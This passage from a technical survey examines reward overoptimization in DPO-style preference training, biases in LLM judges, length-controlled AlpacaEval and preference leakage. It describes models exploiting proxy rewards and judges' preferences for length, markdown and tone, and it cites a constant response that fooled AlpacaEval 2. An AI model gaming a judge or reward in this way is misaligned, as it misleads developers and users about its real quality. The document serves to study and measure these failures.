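Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithmic term, increasing it further cannot raise the limit and risks overoptimizing the proxy. They therefore advise letting the allowed KL divergence grow only with $\log M$. For 60,000 comparisons, about the size of UltraFeedback, $\log M$ is 11.0. Doubling the dataset raises it to 11.7.

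A second epoch on UltraFeedback adds no comparisons, but it usually moves the model further from the reference model. If the result carries over to DPO, an extra epoch can help a model that has not yet made full use of its data, but after that, more epochs mostly add risk. Whether it carries over is unknown. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ and a related reweighting of sampled responses, and they leave language model training and human preferences to future work.

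### The same curve in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using a dataset of preferences between summaries. They compared DPO and IPO with SLiC, whose loss, $\max(0,1-m)$, stops changing the model on a pair once the margin $m$ reaches 1. They tested seven values of DPO's $\beta$ (or its equivalent) for each method and model size, for a total of 63 combinations.

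GPT-4 judged how often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset, and this win rate replaced the gold score. For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. The smallest models moved furthest from the reference model and began to get worse almost immediately. IPO stayed closer to the reference model and was less prone to the decline, with little or none at 6.9 billion parameters, which gives some support to the argument behind IPO.

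The decline also came early. Among the 6.9-billion-parameter models, those with a weak KL constraint did best after about a quarter of the first epoch, and their win rate then fell while KL divergence kept growing. The timing of the peak is approximate because there were only four checkpoints before the end of the epoch. During that epoch the models saw each pair at most once, so repeated training on the same pairs cannot have caused the drop. Stopping after one epoch may therefore be too late to prevent overoptimization.

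Rafailov and colleagues fitted the curve from Gao and colleagues to their win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in $d$ fit about as well, so the data confirm the hump but don't establish which formula describes it. The usual training statistics could not be used to predict the hump, because neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate among models of the same size.

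Longer summaries were only part of the problem. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the DPO loss, the 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimized. They also found that, on the models' own summaries, response length alone predicted the implicit reward most strongly for the smallest models and for models held close to the reference model. They hypothesize that models with little capacity, or little freedom to depart from the reference model, learn simple features first.

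Zephyr's scores, by contrast, held up over three epochs, probably because the model was still on the rising side of the curve, at least as far as the benchmark could detect. A run's position on the curve depends on how far the model has moved, and Zephyr's $\beta$ of 0.1 and very low learning rate kept the movement small. The experiments of Liu and colleagues fit this explanation, since their Mistral model scored higher at $\beta=0.01$ than at Zephyr's 0.1, but lower again at 0.005.

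### Why DPO needs no reward model to go wrong

PPO can exploit a reward model because it repeatedly uses the reward model's scores for responses very different from those in the comparisons. DPO never uses such scores, but if its implicit reward is wrong about an unfamiliar response, the model being trained directly gives that response too much or too little probability.

The DPO loss does little to prevent such errors, because it is computed only on the stored responses. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. In the data, one label ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$, another ranks $y_2$ above $y_1$, and $y_3$ has no label. If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model does the same. The loss is therefore equally low for a model that never gives $y_3$ (probabilities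 of 0.5, 0.5 and 0) and one that gives it 90% of the time (0.05, 0.05 and 0.9).

The problem also arises without contradictory labels. In a second toy experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network with SFT on one short sequence, then on a single preference for that sequence over another. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, both sequences became less likely while the network gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data, which is another case of likelihood displacement. In the summarization experiments, the win rate at first improved as chosen responses became less likely, then later declined.

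*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains why DPO's built-in KL control fails to stop this. Near the start of training, the loss behaves like a reward for widening the gap between the two log-ratios plus a penalty on the square of that gap. The penalty acts like a true KL penalty if the responses are sampled from the current model. But DPO trains on fixed responses, so as the model changes, they resemble its current output less and the penalty restrains it less. In a toy problem with four possible actions, the penalty and the true KL divergence pulled the model in nearly the same direction when $\beta$ was large, but could pull it in opposite directions when $\beta$ was small.

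### Remedies that control the drift

The most direct fix is to sample new responses during training, as PPO does, but this gives up much of DPO's simplicity. Nguyen and colleagues instead keep the stored pairs and change how much each one counts. For each response in a pair, their method, IS-DPO, divides its current probability by its probability under the reference model, then multiplies the pair's loss by both ratios. If both responses have become half as likely, the pair counts for a quarter as much. A cap stops a few pairs from dominating. As training lowers the probability of the stored responses, most pairs lose influence and the model gradually stops changing.

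They tested this on Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and a gold reward model, over two epochs. With $\beta=0.01$, DPO and most of the alternatives did best after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse. IS-DPO settled at $d\approx5.5$, or a KL divergence of about 30, and did not get worse. This is good evidence for the remedy because the experiment measured true quality, as defined by the gold model, throughout training.

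The results on UltraFeedback are less impressive. After one epoch, IS-DPO had a win rate of 6.33% on AlpacaEval 2, against 5.81% for DPO and 6.85% for $\chi$-PO, an earlier method with a stronger penalty on drift. IS-DPO's lead over DPO amounts to about four of the 805 prompts. On MT-Bench, IS-DPO scored 5.44 and DPO 5.39.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents another approach, ε-DPO, which adjusts DPO's $\beta$ for each pair. During training, it estimates whether a slightly lower or higher $\beta$ would separate the chosen response more clearly from the rejected one. If the estimates consistently favor a lower or higher $\beta$, the pair gets that value; otherwise it keeps the current one. The average $\beta$ over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step. The estimates need no extra runs of the model,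 because mixing the outputs of the trained and reference models can approximate a model trained with a different $\beta$.

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) update the reference model during training. Their method, TR-DPO, either blends the trained model into the reference model at every step (a soft update) or replaces the reference model with the trained model at fixed intervals (a hard update). They argue that once the margins are large, the DPO loss becomes so flat that a model that has started to make the stored responses less likely has trouble reversing the decline. A hard update resets every margin to zero, so the pairs regain their full weight. It also removes the constraint to stay near the original SFT model, so TR-DPO permits more total drift but is meant to make that drift less harmful.

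When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on UltraFeedback after their own SFT, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 18.2% with DPO, 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates. On Arena-Hard, the corresponding figures were 15.9%, 21.3% and 20.2%. The next comparison starts from the official chat version of the same model, which wrote its own responses to the UltraFeedback prompts. A small ranking model, PairRM, then picked the best and worst responses.

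| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| TR-DPO, soft updates | 43.5% | 46.8% | 34.7% |
| TR-DPO, hard updates | 42.8% | 47.2% | 32.4% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% |

TR-DPO gained about nine points in the raw win rate but only about three after the length adjustment, so longer answers probably account for much of its raw gain. Its results on Arena-Hard are within the margin of error of DPO's. ε-DPO's gains are more consistent across the three columns, though it scored 8.0 on MT-Bench, the same as DPO.

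The two papers disagree about whether TR-DPO gives better quality for a given amount of drift. Gorbatovski and colleagues, using a Pythia model and GPT-4 grades on 150 provocative prompts, found higher quality than with DPO at the same KL divergence. Lee and colleagues, using a Gemma model with PairRM as the judge, found that TR-DPO drifted further than both DPO and ε-DPO and could not match ε-DPO at equal KL divergence. Both used Anthropic's dialogue dataset, but the disagreement is hard to resolve because their models, prompts and judges differed.

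A higher final score is weak evidence that a method reduces overoptimization. In Lee and colleagues' runs with the Llama chat model, KL divergence and the AlpacaEval 2 score increased together during the single epoch, so there was no visible decline for ε-DPO to prevent. ε-DPO may simply optimize better. The summarization experiment with IS-DPO is more informative because DPO got worse there and IS-DPO did not.

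### A judge that misses the peak

In all of these experiments, the decline is visible only because something other than the stand-in measures quality. A judge that shares some of the stand-in's errors can put the peak in the wrong place. Return to the example with $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.2$, where true quality peaks at $d=7.4$ and its gain is gone at $d=20.1$. Suppose the proxy score rises steadily as $0.6d$, and the judge's score is three quarters true quality and one quarter proxy:

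$$J(d)=0.75\,R(d)+0.25\cdot0.6\,d$$

This score peaks at $d=20.1$, where the model is no better than at the start. The score there is 3.0, compared with 2.2 where true quality peaks. A developer who kept the highest-scoring checkpoint would lose the entire improvement, even though the benchmark would have shown steady progress up to that point. The numbers are invented, but they show that this can happen even if the judge doesn't share most of the stand-in's errors.

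For Zephyr and Tülu 2, GPT-4 both labelled the training data and judged AlpacaEval, so it had roughly the role of the gold model. If the implicit reward had drifted far from GPT-4's preferences, the win rate should have fallen, much as the gold score did in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The rise over three epochs of Tülu 2 is therefore reasonable evidence that this had not happened yet. But Gao and colleagues name a second source of overoptimization, the gap between the labels and what people actually want, and say that their design cannot capture it. A GPT-4 win rate can't capture it either. If GPT-4 overrates confident or detailed answers, a model's win rate can rise with every epoch while the model gets worse for its users. Only a measure that doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgments, such as human ratings or questions with checkable answers, would reveal the decline.

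## What judge models reward besides quality

A judge model is biased if its verdict depends on features that don't make an answer better. Length is the best-known example, but a preference for longer answers is not in itself a bias, because a longer answer may include a step or a warning that the shorter one leaves out. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* therefore splits the win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the length-dependent amount of information in the answer. In the paper's experiments, length influenced the verdicts through the amount of information, which readers may well want.

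A test for bias has to change the feature and keep the content the same. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested for length bias with two sets of answer pairs. In the first set of 50 pairs, one answer was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. In the second set of 25, one answer was a version of the other cut to roughly 40% of its length, so the longer answer was more complete. All five judges picked the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the pairs in the second set, but they differed on the first set, as the last column below shows. The scores are the share of verdicts for the feature minus the share against it, so 0 means no preference and 1 means that the judge always picked the answer with the feature.

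| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Three of the judges clearly preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer, so not all judge models favor length. Ordinary benchmarks don't record whether the extra text in a longer answer is useful, so they can't be used to determine how often the three judges were right to prefer it.

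Newer judges may even penalize padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five language models from 2026 and two older ones on mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. When the clearer answer was padded, all five 2026 judges switched away from it in more than 5% of cases beyond chance, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding. The judges were instructed to ignore length, so these results may not carry over to benchmarks with a different prompt.

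People also vote for longer answers. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, the organization behind Chatbot Arena, added length and formatting to the regression that turns users' votes into a ranking. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS points out that this evidence is observational. If good answers tend to be long, for example because they show their reasoning, the regression attributes some of the effect of their quality to length.

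### Formatting, tone and answer order

Soumik tested for formatting bias by pairing answers in markdown (headings, lists and bold text) with the same content in plain prose. A preference for markdown was the strongest bias he measured, and four of the five judges had it. To check whether markdown simply makes answers easier to read, he had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate at 53%. Two annotators and 30 pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap between the people and most of the judges is large.

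Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict reduced the preference but did not remove it. The figure fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. A model that learns to add headings and lists could therefore gain several points on a benchmark with such a judge, even if its answers contained nothing new.

Tone also affects judges' choices. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. The 2026 judges were no less sensitive to these rewrites than the 2024 ones. On the tone and padding tests together, the accuracy of the five 2026 judges fell from 94–98% to 77–84%. The effect was even larger for "typed decision models", a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical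 model of this kind picked it only 42% of the time, down from 99%. Some of this drop may be justified, since an emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear, and clarity distinguished the better answer from the worse one.

The concern about GPT-4, though, is that it may overrate confidence, which is different from emotion. The closest test in this study added fake citations, which make an answer look better supported than it is. The decision models penalized answers that had them. When the better answer had a fake citation, a typical model's accuracy fell from 66% to 41%. The 2026 language models also showed a bias in this test. This is some evidence that judge models don't simply favor anything that looks authoritative. But some of the fake citations were implausible, so penalizing them may have been correct, and a confident tone could still sway a judge when an answer has no citations.

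Sensitivity to answer order used to be the best-known problem. Lukassen and colleagues compared how many verdicts changed when they swapped the two answers with how many changed when they sent the same prompt again. Swapping changed an additional 37% of verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o, but at most 6% for the 2026 judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports less progress on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer often looks more appealing. The more accurate of its eight judges were also less sensitive to order, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts after a swap.

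Soumik found almost no order bias in any of his judges, including GPT-4o, but he tested for it by showing the judge two identical answers and checking whether it favoured the first or the second. A judge can pass this test by calling a tie and still often change its verdict when two different answers are swapped.

Answer order is also the least likely of these features to explain a win rate that rises over epochs. AlpacaEval shuffles the answers, so a judge that favours the first position helps an early checkpoint as often as a late one. This bias adds noise and makes differences between checkpoints look smaller than they are. Length, formatting and tone could explain the rise because training can change them.

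### How training picks up a judge's preferences

If the labeller has a preference, the labels contain it, and DPO can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose that a model can answer a prompt in a short or a long version with the same content, and that labellers pick the long one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward is $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. The solution to the DPO objective then multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by

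$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.41}{\beta}\right)\approx58\quad\text{for }\beta=0.1.$$

At the optimum, a model that initially wrote the long version 20% of the time would write it 94% of the time. Real training usually stops well before this point, especially at a learning rate as low as Zephyr's. But more epochs can bring the model closer to it, which is one way length can keep growing after the model has learned most of what it can about content from the pairs.

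Tülu 2 did become wordier. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, report the mean length of its AlpacaEval answers, which the benchmark counts in characters:

| Model | Before DPO | After three epochs of DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2, 7B | 1,248 | 1,437 | +15% |
| Tülu 2, 13B | 1,034 | 1,414 | +37% |
| Tülu 2, 70B | 1,011 | 1,414 | +40% |

Zephyr's answers averaged 2,721 characters, almost twice the average for any DPO-trained Tülu 2 model. The paper doesn't give the length of Zephyr's answers before DPO, so we can't tell how much of that length came from preference training.

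The same results suggest that length was only part of the reason for Tülu 2's higher win rates. The 7B model gained 11 points on AlpacaEval with answers that were 15% longer, while the 70B model gained 8.5 points with answers that were 40% longer. However, the 70B model started at 86.6%, so it had less room to improve. The longest answers also did not win most often. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 won 91.2% of its comparisons with answers averaging only 1,090 characters, while Zephyr won 86.3% with longer ones.

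Ivison and colleagues measured length only before and after training. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) tracked it over three epochs on UltraFeedback and found that DPO made answers progressively longer. Answers from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 grew from 262 tokens before DPO to 372 at the end (42%), but those from the chat version of Llama 3 8B hardly changed (421 to 422 tokens). They suspect that Llama's length stayed stable because its extensive earlier training had already included preference training.

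The usual explanation is that chosen responses in preference data tend to be longer than rejected ones. Lu and colleagues argue that the DPO loss adds to the problem, because the log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05, the log-ratio is 20 for a 400-token response and 10 for a 200-token one. A long chosen response can then get a higher implicit reward than a short one without being any better. If the token probabilities fall instead, as they often do in DPO, a long response loses more than a short one.

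Their experiment is more convincing than their argument. They trained Tülu 2 13B separately on two subsets of 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs each, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. The averages below cover five tests with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge.

| Training pairs | DPO, average | SamPO, average | DPO, IFEval | SamPO, IFEval |
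|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response always longer | 50.99 | 50.75 | 37.89 | 38.01 |
| Chosen response always shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 | 6.00 | 33.93 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 51.97 | 52.81 | 43.76 | 44.12 |

The proposed remedy, SamPO, randomly draws the same number of tokens from both responses in each pair and computes the log-ratios from those tokens only, so a longer response no longer contributes more terms to the sum. When the chosen responses were shorter, the model nearly lost the ability to follow IFEval's instructions with ordinary DPO but largely kept it with SamPO. The pairs must therefore have contained useful information that DPO's sum over tokens had prevented the model from using.

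Neither paper counts headings or lists in the answers. Labels from a judge that gives higher scores to answers with markdown could likewise teach a model to use more of it, but these experiments don't show whether that happened to Tülu 2 or Zephyr.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, calculate the length-controlled win rate with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each prompt from three terms:

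$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_m\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The subscript $m$ stands for the tested model and $b$ for the baseline.

- The model term is the advantage that one model has over the other regardless of prompt and length.
- The length term depends on the difference between the two answer lengths, $\ell_m-\ell_b$, divided by the standard deviation $s$ of that difference. The function tanh flattens out, so the first few hundred extra characters count for more than the next few hundred. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how much length matters to the judge when it compares this model's answers with the baseline's.
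- The instruction term accounts for prompts that are harder or easier for the baseline, with $\gamma_x$ as the difficulty of prompt $x$. The baseline might, for example, be much better at programming than at other tasks.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate each prompt's difficulty from all the models on the leaderboard. They then keep these difficulties fixed and fit the remaining coefficients separately for each model, so that adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero, compute the predicted win probability for each of the 805 prompts, and take the average. A model with the same answers as the baseline still scores 50%, and swapping a model with the baseline still turns a score of 30% into 70%.

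This example uses invented numbers for a single typical prompt and leaves out the instruction term. After one epoch, the model term is −1.0 and the answer is as long as the baseline's. After three epochs, the model term has improved to −0.9 and the answer is half a standard deviation longer than the baseline's. With $\phi_m=0.25$, the length term is then $0.25\times\tanh(0.5)\approx0.12$.

| Checkpoint | Model term | Length term | Raw win rate | Length-controlled |
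|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | −1.0 | 0 | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Epoch 3 | −0.9 | 0.12 | 31.3% | 28.9% |

The raw win rate rises by 4.4 points, but only 2.0 points remain after a regression adjustment for length.

The share that disappears can range from almost none of the gain to all of it. Lu and colleagues give both scores for Tülu 2 13B on AlpacaEval 2. "Iterative DPO" in this table replaces the reference model during training, much like the hard updates in TR-DPO.

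| Method | Mean length in tokens | Raw win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 262 | 5.09 | 9.99 |
| DPO | 372 | 10.66 | 15.02 |
| Iterative DPO | 400 | 12.17 | 14.24 |
| SamPO | 339 | 11.77 | 17.60 |

DPO raised the raw score by 5.6 points and the controlled score by 5.0, so most of its gain remained even though the answers were 42% longer. Iterative DPO then raised the raw score by another 1.5 points but lowered the controlled score by 0.8, so it improved on DPO only by the raw score. SamPO had a lower raw score than iterative DPO but the best controlled score in the table.

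Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by prompting models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. For GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline model, the raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on the prompt, while the controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for this increase is only suggestive (p = 0.07), but the smaller effect of the prompts is a strong reason to prefer the controlled score.

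### What the correction misses

The regression has no term for formatting, but lists and headings usually make an answer longer, so controlling for length may remove some of their effect. Similarly, in the human votes on Chatbot Arena, the coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 once LMSYS also controlled for length. However, the judges still had strong preferences between Soumik's markdown pairs, which had the same content, so a correction based on length would leave much of this bias in place. The same is true of tone, because an answer can become warmer or more confident without becoming longer.

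Dubois and colleagues note that other features could be added to the regression in the same way. But researchers can only measure features they already suspect, and training can exploit others.

Correcting for length can also remove real gains in quality. Suppose training teaches a model to list a medicine's side effects when a user asks about the medicine. Its answers become longer and more useful, and they win more often. If the model's wins are concentrated on the prompts where it wrote more, the regression attributes part of the gain to length and removes it. The controlled win rate compares the models as if their answers were equally long, but a useful answer of equal length may not exist for such a question.

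The opposite error is also possible. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, an early version of the correction raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. The regression had attributed the losses to the answers' shortness rather than their lack of content. A penalty on the length coefficient reduced the score to 12.2%, still about three times the raw win rate. Deliberate truncation is an extreme case, but it shows that the controlled score depends on how well the regression separates length from quality.

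*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* introduces AdapAlpaca, which instead matches each tested answer with a baseline answer from the same length range. This avoids predicting what the judge would have preferred at a length the model didn't produce. AdapAlpaca still doesn't control for formatting or tone.

Together, biases can also raise a win rate by much more than a few points. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) report in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a single constant response, unrelated to any of the prompts, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2. A high score is therefore not enough to establish quality, even after the correction for length. These researchers set out to fool the judge, so their result doesn't show that ordinary preference training finds such responses. DPO learns from stored answers to real prompts, and anyone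 who read a few of the model's outputs would notice if it gave the same unrelated response every time.

### Why agreement with people may not extend to checkpoints

Length-controlled AlpacaEval ranks models much as Chatbot Arena's human voters do, which is evidence in favour of its judge model. A benchmark that mainly rewarded length or markdown would be unlikely to produce such similar rankings unless people rewarded those features to the same degree.

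Judges agree with humans less on individual answers than on rankings. When Soumik gave his five judges 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, their verdicts matched the human label 58% to 66% of the time. Agreement reached 71% in the best set-up, where the judge scored several criteria, explained its reasoning and judged each pair in both orders. These figures are lower than the 80% from the original MT-Bench study partly because Soumik counts a tie as a separate verdict. Rankings can still be accurate because random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of prompts. A consistent preference for some feature doesn't cancel out, but it may be small compared with the differences between models.

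To see how this works, suppose that true quality varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points of win rate, and that the judge's biases add an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation between the judge's scores and true quality is then

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2+2^2}}\approx0.98,$$

as high as the one that Dubois and colleagues report. Now take two checkpoints from a single run. If the later one is 1 point better and the judge's biases add 2 points, the judge reports a gain of 3 points, most of which isn't real. If the later one is 1 point worse, the judge still reports a gain of 1 point. The same judge that ranks different models almost perfectly would then get the direction of change wrong.

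Checkpoints from one run are also harder to judge than models from different developers, because their differences are systematic. Different developers' models vary in length and style for many reasons, so the judge's errors may go in either direction. Within a run, every update comes from the same labels. If those labels favour long or heavily formatted answers, later checkpoints will tend to produce longer and more heavily formatted answers. The judge's errors then add up in one direction and look like steady progress.

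AlpacaEval's results show that a win rate can agree closely with human rankings across models and still be heavily biased within one model. The raw win rate had a correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena, yet asking GPT-4 Turbo for more or less detail could move its score by 41 points. Two checkpoints usually differ more subtly than that, but the difference can be of the same kind.

A judge model's agreement with people can also weaken once developers optimize for a benchmark. According to Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaEval originally didn't control for length because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers in the data its developers analysed. When the benchmark became a public leaderboard, models exploited the judge's preferences to a degree that Dubois and colleagues think would probably not have worked on people. Open models that had gone through preference training were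 among those that lost the most places after the length correction.

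## When one model labels the data and scores the test

The suspicion that GPT-4's double role inflated the scores of Zephyr and Tülu 2 rests on a short argument:

1. GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback.
2. GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval and MT-Bench.
3. Training on UltraFeedback moves a model towards GPT-4's preferences.
4. So part of the gain on these benchmarks may be specific to GPT-4, and an unrelated judge would not report it.

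GPT-4 both labeled the data and scored the test, though possibly not in the same version. In late 2023, AlpacaEval did not specify a fixed version of its judge, so Ivison and colleagues used the June 2023 version for all of Tülu 2's scores. AlpacaEval 2 later moved to GPT-4 Turbo.

There is also good evidence that training on the labels teaches a model GPT-4's preferences. A model trained with Zephyr's recipe ordered about 72% of unseen UltraFeedback pairs as GPT-4 had, which it couldn't have done by memorizing labels. The model may also learn GPT-4's quirks. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judge models trained on GPT-4's labels and written feedback ranked GPT-4's own answers too highly, though this result applies to chat models only by analogy.

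The conclusion also assumes that GPT-4's preferences differ from those of people and other judges. They do differ to some extent. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judge models and found that only Skywork lacked a length bias. It also warns that a judge's overall agreement with human labels can hide such peculiarities. The argument therefore shows that part of the gain may be specific to GPT-4, but not how large that part is.

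### Contamination or the purpose of training

Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that GPT-4's double role may be "a hard-to-measure form of eval contamination". Contamination usually means that test questions or answers have ended up in the training data, as TruthfulQA questions did in UltraFeedback. When Ivison and colleagues discovered that overlap, they left TruthfulQA out of every comparison that involved a model trained on UltraFeedback.

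Developers can search the dataset for prompts shared with the test, delete them and train again. That search can't reveal whether using the same model as labeller and judge has affected the scores. Even if every AlpacaEval prompt were new to the model, GPT-4 might still favour answers that its own labels had shaped. New prompts therefore solve the TruthfulQA problem but don't remove this possible bias.

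One reply to Lambert is that preference training is supposed to teach the labeller's preferences. Developers use GPT-4 in place of people both to label the data and to score the test. If it is a good substitute, a model that GPT-4 scores higher will also please people more, and using the same judge for both does no harm. Lambert's post also calls AlpacaEval and MT-Bench the best available proxy for whether people like a model.

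To see where the two positions part, split the gain that GPT-4 reports between two checkpoints into three components:

$$G_{\text{GPT-4}}=q+c+g$$

Here $q$ is the improvement that people would also notice, $c$ comes from features that judge models in general overrate, and $g$, the shared-judge effect, comes from features that only GPT-4 and related models reward. The reply to Lambert holds if $q$ makes up nearly all of the sum.

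Models trained on human labels provide some evidence that $q$ is substantial. In their 2024 comparison of 14 preference datasets, Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 20,465 human votes from Chatbot Arena. The instruction-following average, which combines both versions of AlpacaEval with IFEval, rose from 44.2 to 50.8. UltraFeedback, with three times as many pairs, raised it to 52.8. Human labels therefore produced about three quarters of UltraFeedback's gain without any labelling by GPT-4.

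The remaining two points do not estimate $g$, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. Other human-labelled datasets improved this average much less. HelpSteer reached 45.2 and the human version of AlpacaFarm reached 44.5. Training on the Chatbot Arena votes also lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, so they were hardly better labels overall.

### A weaker KL penalty

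In the same paper, Ivison and colleagues report an experiment that seems to show the effect of the shared judge. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with PPO, using reward models trained on UltraFeedback, and varied the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was highest at the smallest $\beta$ they plotted, where the penalty is weakest, while accuracy fell on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems with checkable answers.

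Their explanation, similar to the argument above, is that the reward models had learned GPT-4's preferences, so optimizing against them more closely made GPT-4 prefer the answers more often. They consider the accompanying losses undesirable in a general-purpose model and compare them to the "alignment tax", a loss of ability in areas like reasoning and maths that earlier researchers had observed during preference training.

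The size of the reward model made a difference. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, the average over all benchmarks dropped sharply as $\beta$ shrank. A 70-billion-parameter one tolerated a weaker penalty and gave its best results at a smaller $\beta$. This agrees with the finding of Gao and colleagues that larger proxies are harder to overoptimize. In their main runs, Ivison and colleagues therefore used different penalties for the two:

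| Reward model | $\beta$ | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 46.0 | 5.0 | 56.8 |
| 13B | 0.05 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 70B | 0.0325 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |

The larger reward model raised the GSM8K score by five points but the AlpacaEval 2 score by less than one. PPO also improved maths considerably at these settings, so closer alignment with GPT-4's labels reduces maths ability only when the penalty becomes too weak. A three-epoch PPO run in the same paper shows a similar difference between the benchmarks.

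The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K test different skills, so a model could get better at conversation and worse at arithmetic. Its answers could also have become longer. No second judge scored the same answers, so the rise on AlpacaEval 2 could be $q$, $c$ or $g$.

Another result in the paper counts against a simple version of the argument, in which only closeness to UltraFeedback's labels matters. When Ivison and colleagues trained the 70B reward model on a mixture that added human-labelled and web data to UltraFeedback, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 26.7 to 31.6, whereas diluting the labels should have lowered it. However, the mixture also included other synthetic preference data, and it made almost no difference with the 13B reward model (25.7 against 26.1).

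### Preference leakage

Measuring $g$ requires giving the same answers to related and unrelated judges. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, did this with models trained for the purpose. Preference leakage is their name for what happens when a judge overrates a model because the model's training data came from that judge or from a relative of it. They distinguish three ways in which the source of the data and the judge can be related:

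- **Same model.** One model both produces the data and judges.
- **Inheritance.** One of the two learned from the other, for example by training on its outputs.
- **Same family.** The two are versions or sizes of one product line, such as GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B, called a "student", on each model's answers. They used the base version of Mistral so that earlier chat training couldn't introduce another model's style. The students then answered the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard prompts, and each of the three large models judged the students against one another.

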